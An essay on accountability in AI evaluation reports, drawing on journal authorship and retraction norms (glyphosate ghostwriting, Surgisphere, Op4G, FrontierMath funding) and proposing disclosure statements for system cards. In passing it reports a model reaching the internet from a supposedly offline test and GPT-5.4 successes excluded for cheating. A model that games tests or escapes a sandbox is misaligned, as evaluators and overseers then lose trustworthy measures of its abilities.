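For van den Berg, readers rely on the names on a paper to know whose judgement they are getting and who will answer for it, so wrong names deprive them of that information even if every sentence is correct. Borgert and colleagues treat authorship as secondary to whether the conclusions are sound, so for them the proper reply to a suspect paper is a scientific rebuttal. Bayer considers the authors to be whoever controlled and approved the text.

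Bayer's view fits poorly with the ICMJE conditions. Authors must approve the text, but their approval does not justify leaving out someone else who qualified. If the employees only wrote, they might not have qualified, but the authors should then have acknowledged their writing. However, ICMJE's rules were shorter in 2000, and a toxicology journal did not have to follow them.

The disagreement between van den Berg and his critics is harder to settle because they are partly answering different questions. Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University, says in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that unclear authorship does not automatically make results wrong. He is right, but unclear authorship can change how much the results should persuade anyone.

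Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that a product is safe. Independent reviewers would call it safe 90% of the time if it is, and 30% of the time if it isn't. After a favourable review, the reader's confidence should be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

The manufacturer's own staff might call it safe 99% of the time if it is and 95% of the time if it isn't. The same favourable review then justifies a confidence of only

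0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a reader who discovers hidden authorship should let their confidence in the product's safety fall almost to what it was before they read the paper, but no lower, because ghostwriting is not evidence that the product is dangerous. Later independent reviews can restore the lost confidence, as Borgert and colleagues say, but that confidence then comes from the reviews, not from the 2000 paper.

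Authorship also matters more when readers cannot check the data. The review relied on unpublished company studies, so most readers had to trust the people who had seen them. Readers of AI evaluations usually have to do the same, because they cannot see the logs.

### Who should sign an AI evaluation

The ICMJE conditions give fairly clear answers for four common ways of dividing the work between a developer, an evaluator and an AI model.

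| Division of work | Authors | Named in another role | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor runs all the experiments and the developer writes the paper | The developer's writers, plus the contractor's test designers if they review and approve the text | Contractor staff who only carried out runs | The contractor for the environment and logs; the developer for the analysis and text |
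| The evaluator writes and the developer edits | The evaluator's researchers | The developer, as sponsor and reviewer | The evaluator for its findings; the developer for data it supplied |
| The developer summarizes the evaluator's report in an unsigned system card | The developer, with a named officer responsible | The evaluator, as author of the original report | The developer for the summary; the evaluator for its report |
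| An AI model does much of the testing or analysis | The people who directed and checked it | The model and version, in the methods | The same people |

When a contractor runs the experiments, its engineers have usually contributed enough to be authors, because designing a test involves many decisions that affect the score. The developer should therefore show them the draft. If the contract forbids this, they cannot be authors, and listing them would mislead readers about who approved the paper. The developer should instead state in the paper that the contractor ran the tests and had no part in the text.

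It can also be unclear which of the two companies is responsible for an error. When Claude reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline, Anthropic could say that the instructions it wrote were as it intended, and Irregular could say the same of the network it built. If authors from both companies had accepted accountability for the whole evaluation, they would have had to establish which part was wrong, and readers would have known whom to ask.

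When an evaluator writes a report and the developer edits it, the kind of editing determines whether the developer is also an author. Checking facts and removing trade secrets does not make it one, but rewriting the conclusions could. An evaluator that no longer agrees with the conclusions should take its name off the report. Most cases lie in between. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI selected the transcripts, and its comments led the three investigators to change the report's emphasis and tone. Selecting data is a real contribution to a study, but in an outside investigation of OpenAI, it makes more sense to name the company as a sponsor that supplied the data and commented on the draft than to list its employees as authors. The investigators in effect did this.

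ICMJE's advice on contracts is harder to satisfy. A medical author who followed it would try to avoid a contract like METR's, which gave OpenAI the power to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the sponsor never used that power. METR could reasonably reply that the evaluation would not have happened without the contract.

The developer is the author of an evaluation summary in an unsigned system card, even if the summary closely follows the evaluator's report. The evaluator may not have seen the summary, let alone approved it. A developer can avoid confusion by showing the evaluator the summary and disclosing whether the evaluator agreed with the wording. Naming an evaluator without reporting any findings, as OpenAI did with two government institutes in its card for o3 and o4-mini, comes close to what medical editors call guest authorship. The institutes' names add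 credibility, but there is no published claim for which the institutes could be held accountable.

If a report names only a company as its author, readers have no specific person to ask about it. ICMJE accepts a group as an author only if the paper identifies the members who meet its conditions for authorship. A developer could come close to this standard by naming one officer responsible for each section on outside tests and for investigating complaints about it, without listing the hundreds of people behind a system card.

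An AI model cannot be an author under ICMJE's rules, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. This practical objection would hold even if the model did the analysis perfectly. If a model misreads a log, no employer can ask it to explain the error a year later, and the developer may have withdrawn it by then. The people who chose to rely on the model have to answer for its mistakes. ICMJE asks authors to describe AI help with analysis in the methods and AI help with writing in the acknowledgements.

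The authors also need to have checked enough to accept that responsibility honestly. The Hugging Face investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries were too trusting of the agents, so readers could discount findings based only on those summaries. Borgert and colleagues likewise disclosed that AI had helped them search databases and had combined their summaries into a rough first draft. The misattributed reference may have come from an AI tool, reference software or human error. Its origin doesn't affect accountability, because Borgert corrected it on behalf of all the authors.

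An AI model can also have an indirect conflict of interest. If a developer's model grades that developer's newest model, the grader may share the newer model's blind spots or favour its style. This is a reason to name the grader's exact version, even when it played a small part in the work, so that readers can consider the possible bias.

### Whether journal norms apply to system cards

These rules do not bind documents published outside journals. Journals enforce their norms by refusing and retracting papers. For instance, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* now refuses any manuscript supported by tobacco companies (Undark, 2025). A developer publishes its system card on its own website, where no outside editor can refuse it. Authorship rules apply only if someone later turns the same results into a paper for a journal or conference.

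System cards can reasonably be treated as corporate reports. Readers know that OpenAI wrote OpenAI's card, so its authorship isn't hidden as Monsanto's was. The company is responsible for what it publishes, and naming employees might only expose them to harassment by critics and recruitment by competitors. A card also has to be published with the model, often after weeks of hurried testing, and a developer that had to settle authorship for hundreds of contributors might publish less.

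Yet corporate reporting is stricter about responsibility than this argument suggests. In the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports. The outside auditor signs a separate opinion, which the company cannot replace with its own summary. A system card that followed this model would include a named executive's certification and each evaluator's signed findings.

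The case for scientific norms rests on how developers use the cards. Developers report experiments in them, with methods, success rates and sometimes confidence intervals, and researchers and officials cite the cards as evidence. Developers also name outside evaluators because readers trust a result more when it seems to come from someone with less at stake, which is why Monsanto valued outside authors. In an email, Drake called the review a publication "by independent experts" and described the company's plan to use it to defend Roundup around the world. A developer that names its evaluators openly is not ghostwriting, but it gains the same kind of credibility from them, so readers need to know whether the evaluators wrote or approved the text, or only supplied material for it.

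Full author lists would add little to most system cards. The rules about sponsors and accountability are more useful, and they don't require a journal. A card can state what the developer did in each outside test, who wrote the account of it, whether the evaluator approved that account, and who will investigate errors. The ordinary standards of a corporate report are enough for passages that are entirely the developer's own work and claim no outside support.

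## When an evaluation should be corrected or retracted

A developer that names someone to investigate errors in its system card must also decide what that person should publish after finding one. Journals have three kinds of notice. A correction fixes a mistake without withdrawing the paper. An expression of concern warns readers that a result is in doubt and under investigation. A retraction means that readers should not rely on the result. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* asks journals to keep retracted papers public, label them clearly and explain why they were retracted.

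Many journals take their rules for corrections and retractions from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that advises editors and publishers. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), which replaced the 2019 version, state that retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors. An honest mistake can therefore justify a retraction, and a retraction does not by itself imply misconduct.

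### COPE's grounds

Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society, condensed the new guidance into criteria for each notice in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*. Her list, which is not an official COPE document, comes to roughly this:

| Notice | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Correction | A small error that leaves the conclusions intact and involves no misconduct |
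| Expression of concern | Serious and credible doubts, but inconclusive evidence; an institution that is still investigating or refuses to; authors who cannot yet supply information; a breach of policy that nobody can resolve, such as data that have since disappeared |
| Retraction | Clear evidence of unreliable, misrepresented or fabricated findings; clear evidence of misconduct, including failure to disclose a major conflict of interest; authorship that nobody can verify, or serious concerns about accountability; a review whose conclusions rely on corrected or retracted work |

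COPE's 2019 list of grounds for retraction did not include unverifiable authorship. COPE added it largely because of paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. But the wording about accountability could also cover a genuine study if nobody will say who carried it out.

COPE also lists "any form of misrepresentation" as a ground for retraction, and gives deception, fraud, fictitious authors and undisclosed use of AI as examples. A false claim that an evaluator ran a test independently would fit this description, even if every number in the report were right.

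COPE also wants readers to hear about problems sooner. An editor should publish an expression of concern if resolving a credible doubt will take "some time (eg several months)". The notice may be followed by a correction, a retraction or a finding that nothing was wrong, or it may stay in place permanently if nobody can settle the question. Editors should not delay a retraction because authors are uncooperative or an institution has not finished its investigation. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that COPE should have set a deadline of a few weeks between deciding to retract and publishing the notice. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that cases vary too much in length for a fixed time frame. But she was speaking of the time an editor needs to reach a decision, and Grey's deadline would start only after that, so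 her reply does not really address his point.

### Whether a hidden interest must have changed the result

COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2020), a web summary of the 2019 text, made an undisclosed interest a ground for retraction only if the editor thought it would have "unduly affected" how people interpreted the work or how editors and reviewers judged it. Disputed authorship was not usually enough for retraction if there was no reason to doubt the findings. Inman's condensed list of the 2025 grounds includes neither qualification.

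Editors and researchers still disagree about whether an "impact on conclusions" test should apply. In one week in 2026, Retraction Watch ran a guest post calling for an end to the test and reported that *The Lancet* had retracted a half-century-old commentary on talc for undisclosed industry ties. A few months later, the 66 researchers who wanted the glyphosate review reinstated took the opposite position. Borgert and colleagues wrote that retracting a paper without scientific flaws "isn't protection-it is censorship".

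Borgert and colleagues' best evidence is a 2017 statement from the European Food Safety Authority, which said that ghostwriting of the review would not have altered the authority's own risk assessment and that the review's declaration of interests had been clear to its staff. If the findings hold up, a retraction label misleads the many readers who take it to mean that a paper is false. Borgert and colleagues also object to judging a paper from 2000 by later standards, and fear that companies and universities will become reluctant to work together. A rule that makes non-disclosure sufficient grounds for retraction also gives litigants a reason to search old papers for missing declarations.

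An author who conceals a sponsor's role also conceals the evidence of what the sponsor did. This makes it harder to answer the usual objection to retraction, that nobody can show how the paper would have turned out without the sponsor. If critics must prove the sponsor had an effect before a journal acts, the papers whose authors hid the most will be the hardest to retract.

A stricter rule might also deter concealment, since an author who risks only a late correction loses little by keeping quiet. But using retraction as a deterrent fits badly with COPE's principle that retraction is not a punishment, and journals, unlike universities and employers, mostly cannot discipline people.

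GMWatch, a campaign site, quotes the retraction notice for the glyphosate review, in which the editor, Martin van den Berg, argued that not knowing which parts Monsanto's employees wrote "creates uncertainty about the integrity of the conclusions drawn". Both he and Borgert and colleagues care about the conclusions, but they disagree about the burden of proof. Van den Berg considered a doubt that nobody could resolve enough to retract the review, while Borgert and colleagues want someone to find a flaw first.

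The fair burden of proof depends on whether anyone can measure a hidden interest's effect without trusting the people who hid the interest. A commentary like the one on talc offers readers little except its author's judgement, so a hidden tie removes most of their reason to believe it. But someone else can often repeat a test to check its score. It makes sense to ask for evidence of an effect when a rerun would supply it, and otherwise to accept unresolved doubt as sufficient.

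### Data from an outside firm

Editors have also retracted papers because the authors could not vouch for data obtained from a company. The best-known case involves Surgisphere, a small American firm that claimed to hold patient records from hundreds of hospitals. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study based on about 96,000 of these records. It linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19, to a higher death rate, and the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug.

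Outside researchers soon noticed that the study counted more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. *The Lancet* corrected the Australian data, then published an expression of concern, and retracted the study on 4 June, 13 days after publication. Three of the four authors had asked for the retraction because Surgisphere, which the fourth author ran, refused to give the full data to the independent reviewers they had arranged. Surgisphere cited its agreements with clients. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on the firm's data on the same day as *The Lancet*'s retraction.

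The early correction did some harm because it treated the Australian figure as an isolated error, when the more important question was whether the database was genuine. A correction is the wrong notice to publish before the cause of an error is known.

In a slower case, Op4G, a market research company founded in 2010, told clients that its survey respondents shared their payments with charities. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced charges against eight people connected with Op4G and a second company, Slice, in *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*. According to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026), the indictment covers 2014 to 2023. Employees, their friends and their relatives filled in surveys for money. The firm also recruited fake respondents, whom it called "ants", in several countries,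 and often mixed their answers with real ones. The scheme unravelled because Kristen Tripphahn, who joined as chief operating officer in 2022, became a whistleblower. At least three of the accused have since pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy*.

Most of the clients were businesses, but several universities and hospitals had also bought data. Their researchers reacted in different ways:

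- David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had hired Op4G in 2020 for a federally funded study of mindfulness. He scrapped the data before publishing and collected everything again. The numbers changed slightly and the main findings held.
- Allison Lazard of the University of North Carolina and her coauthors asked *The Journal of Adolescent and Young Adult Oncology* to retract a 2023 study. The notice, published in June 2026, says they "cannot conclusively infer that fraudulent data was provided to them" but have lost confidence in their conclusions.
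- A University of Chicago team had used Op4G to survey 3,200 people for two studies. A spokesman told Retraction Watch that the university would make any appropriate corrections or retractions.

Lazard and her coauthors had already withdrawn another paper. The JMIR Editorial Office's *Retraction* (2025) reports that an outside contractor collected all its survey data in December 2021, that the authors learned of the alleged fraud in June 2025, and that they could no longer confirm how the contractor had obtained the answers. The notice, published on 5 September 2025, does not name the contractor, so other researchers who had bought data from the same firm would not have learned from it that their data might be fake.

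In both cases, it was enough for the editors that the whole paper depended on data nobody could check. They didn't first have to prove that particular records were false. Victorson's experience shows that such a paper may still be roughly right. For example, if a fifth of the people in each group of an experiment answered at random, a real difference of 10 percentage points would tend to shrink to 8. But fake respondents who tried to give plausible answers could produce a difference where there was none, and a reader with only the published averages cannot tell which happened.

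A developer that publishes a contractor's score is in much the same position as these authors. If the contractor cannot or will not produce the logs, the developer should stop presenting the score as sound, even if nobody has shown it to be wrong.

### Two papers that MIT stopped supporting

Universities can publicly reject a paper that no journal has accepted. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted on arXiv a study of an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. He reported that teams using the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. After complaints and a confidential review, MIT announced on 16 May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

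MIT told Toner-Rodgers to ask arXiv to withdraw the paper, but he did not, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. Since arXiv let only authors withdraw their own work, MIT wrote to arXiv directly and asked it to mark the paper as withdrawn. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) could have guided arXiv, because they already allowed that they might apply to preprints (papers posted before peer review).

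MIT's statement warned readers quickly and clearly, but it did not include the evidence for its conclusion. Readers could not tell whether the company had ever supplied data or which results were affected. Institutions often cannot disclose more. Natalie Ridgway, COPE's executive officer, pointed out in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that American law limits what institutions may share from a misconduct investigation.

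Researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management wrote the other paper with employees of Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk. They claimed that AI drove about 80% of ransomware attacks, in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In late 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected that they had attributed AI use to nearly every major ransomware group without evidence. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was updating an early working paper.

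The problem with the ransomware paper was its evidence, not its disclosure. Readers knew who had written it and could see that Safe Security profits from fear of cyberattacks. Removing the paper was a poor remedy because people had already repeated the 80% figure, and anyone who looked up the source would have found neither the original argument nor an explanation of what was wrong with it. ICMJE's practice of keeping the paper in place under a clear label would have served them better.

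### How AI evaluators and developers correct their numbers

Evaluators of AI models also publish corrections, though they rarely use the journals' terms. In March 2026 METR changed how it calculates time horizons and announced the change itself. The new method lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals a little over five weeks of progress (log₂(1/0.8) × 4 months ≈ 1.3 months). The cut is small compared with the usual uncertainty in these estimates, which ranged from 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The revised values still show time horizons lengthening rapidly, so METR was right to treat the change as a correction rather than a retraction.

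METR's January table still shows the older values. Keeping it online lets people trace quoted numbers to their source, but readers who find it first will think its values are current unless it links to the later ones.

Epoch AI had a much larger problem with FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI secretly funded. In June 2026, about a year and a half after announcing the benchmark, Epoch released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 48 problems to 43. Epoch lists an audit of the FrontierMath data among its 2026 work with OpenAI. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because, with a wrong answer key, correct solutions are usually marked as failures, which lowers scores. That interest is no reason to reject the corrections, but Epoch should say who proposed each one, because a company can more easily spot errors in problems whose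 solutions it has.

Epoch called the corrected set "v2" and gave its hardest tier its own page, so readers can tell new scores from old ones. By COPE's standard, errors on this scale are too large for a correction. The nearest equivalent in publishing is retracting a paper and replacing it with a corrected version, which journals sometimes do after a large but honest mistake. The old scores remain useful for rough comparisons between models evaluated on the same test, but they no longer reliably measure what fraction of hard problems a model can solve.

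OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, as a replacement for an older benchmark in which its own audit had found faulty tests. It later withdrew the recommendation. Other developers can see from this that they should stop using SWE-bench Pro, but readers still don't know how to interpret a SWE-bench Pro score in a system card published a few months earlier. To help them, OpenAI would have to attach a notice to each old score, or at least publish an estimate of how much SWE-bench Pro's faults could have changed it.

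### A score from a misconfigured environment

Suppose a system card reports that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking challenges (30%) without internet access. The developer concludes that the model is below its 50% threshold for adding safeguards. A month later, the evaluator discovers that some of the test machines were connected to the internet, as happened in Irregular's tests.

The developer should publish an expression of concern at once, because it knows about a credible fault but not yet how many challenges the fault affected. It should name the score and describe the fault in a sentence, without guessing at the result of the investigation. It does not have to wait for the evaluator to finish investigating, just as a journal editor does not have to wait for a university's investigation.

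The right response depends on what the logs show. Suppose they show that 6 of the 40 challenges were affected, and that the model had solved 2 of those 6 and 10 of the other 34. Whether the model failed or solved all 6 in a proper rerun, its total would be between 10 and 16, or 25% to 40%. The conclusion still holds across that range, so a correction that gives the range is enough.

Now suppose the fault affected 20 challenges. The model had solved 5 of those and 7 of the unaffected 20, so a proper test could give anything from 7 to 27 out of 40, or 18% to 68%. The developer no longer has evidence that the model is below 50%, so it should retract the score. It can publish a new one after repeating the 20 challenges. These bounds are deliberately pessimistic, since a fault seldom reverses every result, but a developer that wants to rely on a narrower range should have to justify it.

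If the evaluator has deleted the logs and nobody can say which machines were connected, the expression of concern should be permanent. COPE allows this for papers whose data have disappeared.

In each case the notice should apply only to the affected result. A system card reports many tests, and a fault in one network does not cast doubt on a separate biology exam. But the notice should also cover any later document that relies on the result. COPE treats a review's dependence on retracted work as a ground for retraction, and a chart that compares a new model with a faulty score for its predecessor has a similar weakness.

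When several developers share an evaluator, the notices should be linked. When journals retract a batch of manipulated papers, COPE asks them to state in each notice that the paper belongs to a group with the same problem. It also asks them to offer innocent authors a fresh review before the notices go out. Irregular and its clients could have adapted the linked notices in the summer of 2026 by publishing a common notice that listed every published score from an affected environment, or confirmed that there were none. Readers of any one system card would then have known to look at the others.

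### A sound score with a hidden funder

A different card might report a score of 60% on a test that the developer secretly paid for. Suppose the payment is later revealed, and a second evaluator with no tie to the developer repeats the test on the same stored model and gets 59%. Under the 2025 grounds, an editor could probably retract the result for failure to disclose a major conflict of interest. A correction would be better, because a retraction would lead readers to discard a number that the second evaluator has just confirmed.

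The correction has to be a visible notice, dated and placed next to the score. It should identify the funder, what the funder saw or approved before publication, and when the developer knew the disclosure was missing. When Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI in its FrontierMath paper, it fell short because it did not tell readers that earlier versions had omitted the acknowledgement.

A developer should correct a false description of a test even if the score has been confirmed. If the card wrongly described the evaluation as "independent", the developer should retract that word and leave the score. Partial retraction is hard for a journal, which normally retracts whole papers, but easy for a card that consists of separate findings.

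When nobody has repeated a test, undisclosed funding becomes a reason to doubt the score itself, and the score should carry an expression of concern. OpenAI's December 2024 score of 25% for o3 has still not been replicated, because Epoch later tested a different version of the model. It should carry an expression of concern until OpenAI lets someone test the stored December model.

Retraction would be justified if the funder had shaped the result and no rerun could remove the funder's influence. For example, an expert panel might judge that a model poses little biological risk. If the developer had chosen the panel and edited its conclusions without disclosing it, readers would have almost nothing left to rely on, much as with a ghostwritten review. The developer could convene a new panel, but its opinion would be new evidence and would not make the original judgement reliable.

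### Who issues the notice

COPE leaves the final decision on retraction to the editor, to keep business interests out of it, except when the editor has a conflict of interest. A system card has no editor, and the developer that writes and publishes it also sells the model it describes. A journal editor with that conflict would have to step aside, but no one else is in place to make the decision for a developer.

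Ridgway describes a system in which editors judge whether a paper is credible and the authors' institutions judge whether anyone is to blame. The system card also lacks this division of labour. A developer investigating its own card has to make both judgements, and an employee who says that a score is unreliable may seem to be accusing a colleague or a supplier. After the incident in Irregular's tests, OpenAI relied on Irregular's own investigation, so the firm that had built the faulty environment was the main source on how far the fault extended.

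Editors are far from perfect judges. Retraction Watch notes that journals sometimes take years to open an investigation or act on one. Borgert and colleagues say that Van den Berg signed the glyphosate retraction without his co-editors, while he told Retraction Watch that his decision was fully independent and followed COPE's guidelines. But readers who doubted the glyphosate review could write to the journal's editor instead of Monsanto, and two who did had an answer within months.

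The easiest remedy is for developers to publish a correction policy and a dated changelog for each system card, as Anthropic already does for Claude Opus 4.5. Old versions should stay online. These steps make corrections easy to find, though the developer still decides which errors to record.

A contract could also give the evaluator the right to issue a notice about its own result without the developer's approval. Journal coauthors can do something similar. Three of the *Lancet* authors could ask for a retraction even though the fourth controlled the data. The notice need not include confidential information. "We no longer stand behind our result on page 40, because the test machines had internet access" would be enough for an expression of concern. The developer could have a short fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to object that a particular phrase would expose a security weakness, and the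 evaluator could then publish the rest.

An evaluator may be reluctant to use such a right if it hopes for more work or is itself at fault. Irregular, for example, had good reason to keep quiet about which scores its environments had affected. The clause should therefore require whoever discovers a serious fault to tell the other party within days, and require both to publish a notice by a set date. If either refuses, the other may publish alone. A duty to publish would not have helped Anthropic learn any sooner that its tests were connected to the internet, but once Anthropic had told Irregular on 27 July, both would have had to say which published scores were in doubt.

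If both parties agree to stay silent, neither will publish much. An outside body could partly fill the gap by taking complaints from anyone, asking both companies to respond, and entering a notice in a public register whether or not they agree. COPE's experience gives some idea of how much such a body can achieve. It is not a regulator, as Ridgway stresses, and it has power only over its members. In 2026 it brought back a mandatory code of conduct because members had found its previous framework too vague, and it is revising its complaints process. One Retraction Watch reader complained that journals hide behind COPE's guidelines instead of following them.

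A register would have less power over a developer than an editor has over an author, because it could not withdraw a system card. But researchers and officials who checked the register before citing a card would see any notice about its scores, and a developer that had left a notice unanswered for six months would have to explain why to each of them.

The evaluator's duty to publish is the most useful of these remedies for faults in the environment, because the evaluator has the logs and can usually tell which runs are doubtful. It does little about the developer's mistakes, such as supplying the wrong model version or leaving out who paid. The evaluator may never learn that it tested the wrong version, and it may have agreed by contract not to disclose who paid, as Epoch did with FrontierMath. A contract that lets an evaluator correct a score should therefore also let it correct the record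 of who commissioned the test.

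## What a disclosure statement should contain

A disclosure statement is a fixed list of questions about how a result came about, with the answers printed next to the result. It would provide a published record of who commissioned a test, without which an evaluator has no record to correct. Several groups have drafted such lists. They agree fairly well on what readers need to know about the model and the test, but much less on what they need to know about money and contracts.

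### What reports have left out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to early 2025. For each kind of information, a report got two points for full coverage, one for minimal coverage and none if it left the information out. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluator tested and 1.15 for how. It was only 0.35 for the evaluator's access and resources, and 0.15 for "integrity", which covers the choice of evaluator and the evaluator's pay, conflicts of interest and contract.

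That 0.15 comes entirely from three reports that scored one point each. All three came from developers, and they mostly described the terms for people whose performance was compared with the model's. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and AISI all scored zero on integrity. Only five of the 20 reports gave readers a way to submit corrections, and none explained when its results would become out of date.

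A zero means that a report omitted the information, which doesn't imply that anyone was hiding something. A report could earn full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The sample is small, and METR has since described some of its contract terms in detail. One of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed, who writes such reports, attributed such omissions to a lack of time and a belief that technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

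### Five proposals compared

Staufer and colleagues propose a template, the audit card, that would fill these gaps. It can be a separate document or a section of a system card.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set 28 criteria for reporting question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. A report gets half a point for each criterion it meets minimally and a full point for each it meets completely.

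OpenAI's May 2026 playbook lists details that reports on outside tests should give. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is mainly advice on running automated tests. Nine countries and the European Union developed it together and published it in July 2026. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes five minimum disclosures for evaluators of every kind.

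All five proposals are voluntary. In the table, "requires" means that an item is in the proposal's template or stated minimum, "recommends" means that the proposal advises it, and "partly" means that the proposal covers something narrower. The first column of answers follows the audit card's six features and the 24 aspects from which Staufer and colleagues built them.

| Field | Staufer and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues | OpenAI | International Network | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
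|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Requires expertise and background | Partly: test writers and graders | Omits | Omits | Partly: relationship with the developer |
| Funder | Requires | Omits | Omits | Omits | Partly: as a conflict of interest |
| Other financial ties | Requires | Omits | Omits | Omits | Requires |
| Who designed and ran the test | Partly: how evaluator and developer worked together | Partly: designers, and the developer's role in joint work | Omits | Omits | Partly: how the questions came about |
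| Model version | Requires | Requires | Recommends | Recommends | Requires |
| Access | Requires | Partly: safeguards | Partly: safeguards and tools | Partly: safeguards | Omits |
| Time | Requires | Partly: time to interpret results | Partly: the model's running time | Omits | Omits |
| Discarded runs | Leaves to other guides | Partly: number of runs, excluded questions | Recommends | Partly: discarded settings | Omits |
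| Developer's review | Partly: contract terms | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Redactions | Permits | Requires an outside statement on sensitive omissions | Permits | Omits | Partly: a description of withheld data |
| Incidents | Omits | Omits | Omits | Partly: a record of faults and fixes | Omits |
| Corrections | Requires a way to submit them | Omits | Omits | Partly: version numbers for tests | Omits |

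Every proposal covers the model version, and McCaslin and colleagues have the best rule for it. The report must state whether the tested model was identical to the released one. If it was not, a full score also requires an estimate of how much the two differ in ability. McCaslin and colleagues count only information in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a disclosure in a separate paper.

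The playbook is strongest on discarded runs. It recommends that evaluators explain which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, excluding successes that came from cheating cut the estimated time horizon from roughly 13 hours to about 6.

The International Network advises evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected before the final test, and to adjust prompts and settings on different questions from those used for the published score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the final test. An evaluator that tunes its prompts on the final questions will tend to overstate the model's ability, even if it never discards a run.

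Only Staufer and colleagues ask directly about funding. In a sample passage by McCaslin and colleagues, the graders are paid and have no continuing conflicts of interest, but none of their 28 criteria requires a report to mention either fact. Four of the eight authors worked at METR or SecureBio, which both test AI models, so they presumably knew that money mattered. The group set out to improve technical reporting, which probably explains the omission. OpenAI's list has the same gap, as does the company's later summary of it in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

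The developer's review gets even less attention, and the contract may prevent an evaluator from describing it. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 define confidential information to include the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's own work product. An evaluator bound by those terms would need OpenAI's written permission to tell readers what OpenAI could change or remove. OpenAI has sometimes allowed this, as METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people will still be deciding whether to trust the model. A developer that supports disclosure should therefore attach the blank form to the contract and agree in advance that the evaluator may publish the answers.

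### A statement for one real test

Pattern Labs' test of o3, OpenAI's 2025 model, is a good trial for such a form because it is ordinary and involves no known scandal. OpenAI described the test in a short passage of its system card and explained, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which versions of o3 it had given to outside assessors. The statement below draws on these sources and on OpenAI's general account of its outside testing. Square brackets mark what the system card passage leaves open.

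> Pattern Labs, a commercial firm now called Irregular, tested OpenAI's o3 on 36 hacking challenges. OpenAI offers all outside assessors a fee or free use of its models. [Whether Pattern Labs accepted, and how much it received. Any other business between the two companies.]
>
> Pattern Labs apparently carried out the runs. [Who wrote the challenges. Whose computers the model worked on.] OpenAI gave its outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. [Which of these produced the scores. How long Pattern Labs had.]
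>
> The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. [How many runs these figures rest on. How many runs Pattern Labs discarded, and why.]
>
> OpenAI reviews and approves outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. [Whether Pattern Labs approved OpenAI's summary. What OpenAI removed.]
>
> [Any incidents during the test. Any later corrections. The person who will answer questions about the result.]

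OpenAI and Pattern Labs could probably supply every missing detail in an afternoon, and none of those details would help anyone attack a network. The model version matters most, because if the scores came from an early checkpoint, Pattern Labs' reassuring conclusion may not hold for the released o3.

A disclosure form should not allow blanks, because a reader cannot tell whether a blank means "none" or "we would rather not say". The evaluator should have to fill in every field, either with an answer or with "none", "unknown" or "prohibited by contract".

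### What the forms would have revealed

Epoch AI would have had to disclose OpenAI's part in FrontierMath if it had honestly completed an audit card, which includes funding sources, or met the Canadian minimum, which includes the evaluator's relationship with the developer. Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI without permission, so its honest answer might have been "the contract does not let us say", but even that would have warned readers that information was being withheld.

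McCaslin and colleagues' standard might also have worked if extended to mathematics. It requires a report to state what the developer did if the developer and another organization created a test together. But OpenAI commissioned and owned the problems without writing them, so it could have argued that it was not a co-creator. It would be better to ask who paid for the test, who owns it, and who wrote it.

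Following the playbook and the International Network's advice would not have revealed the funding. Both deal with contamination, which means training a model on the test's questions or answers. By its own account, OpenAI did not train on the FrontierMath problems, so it could have reported no contamination while holding most of the solutions. A disclosure form should therefore also list who had the questions and answers before the test, regardless of how they used them.

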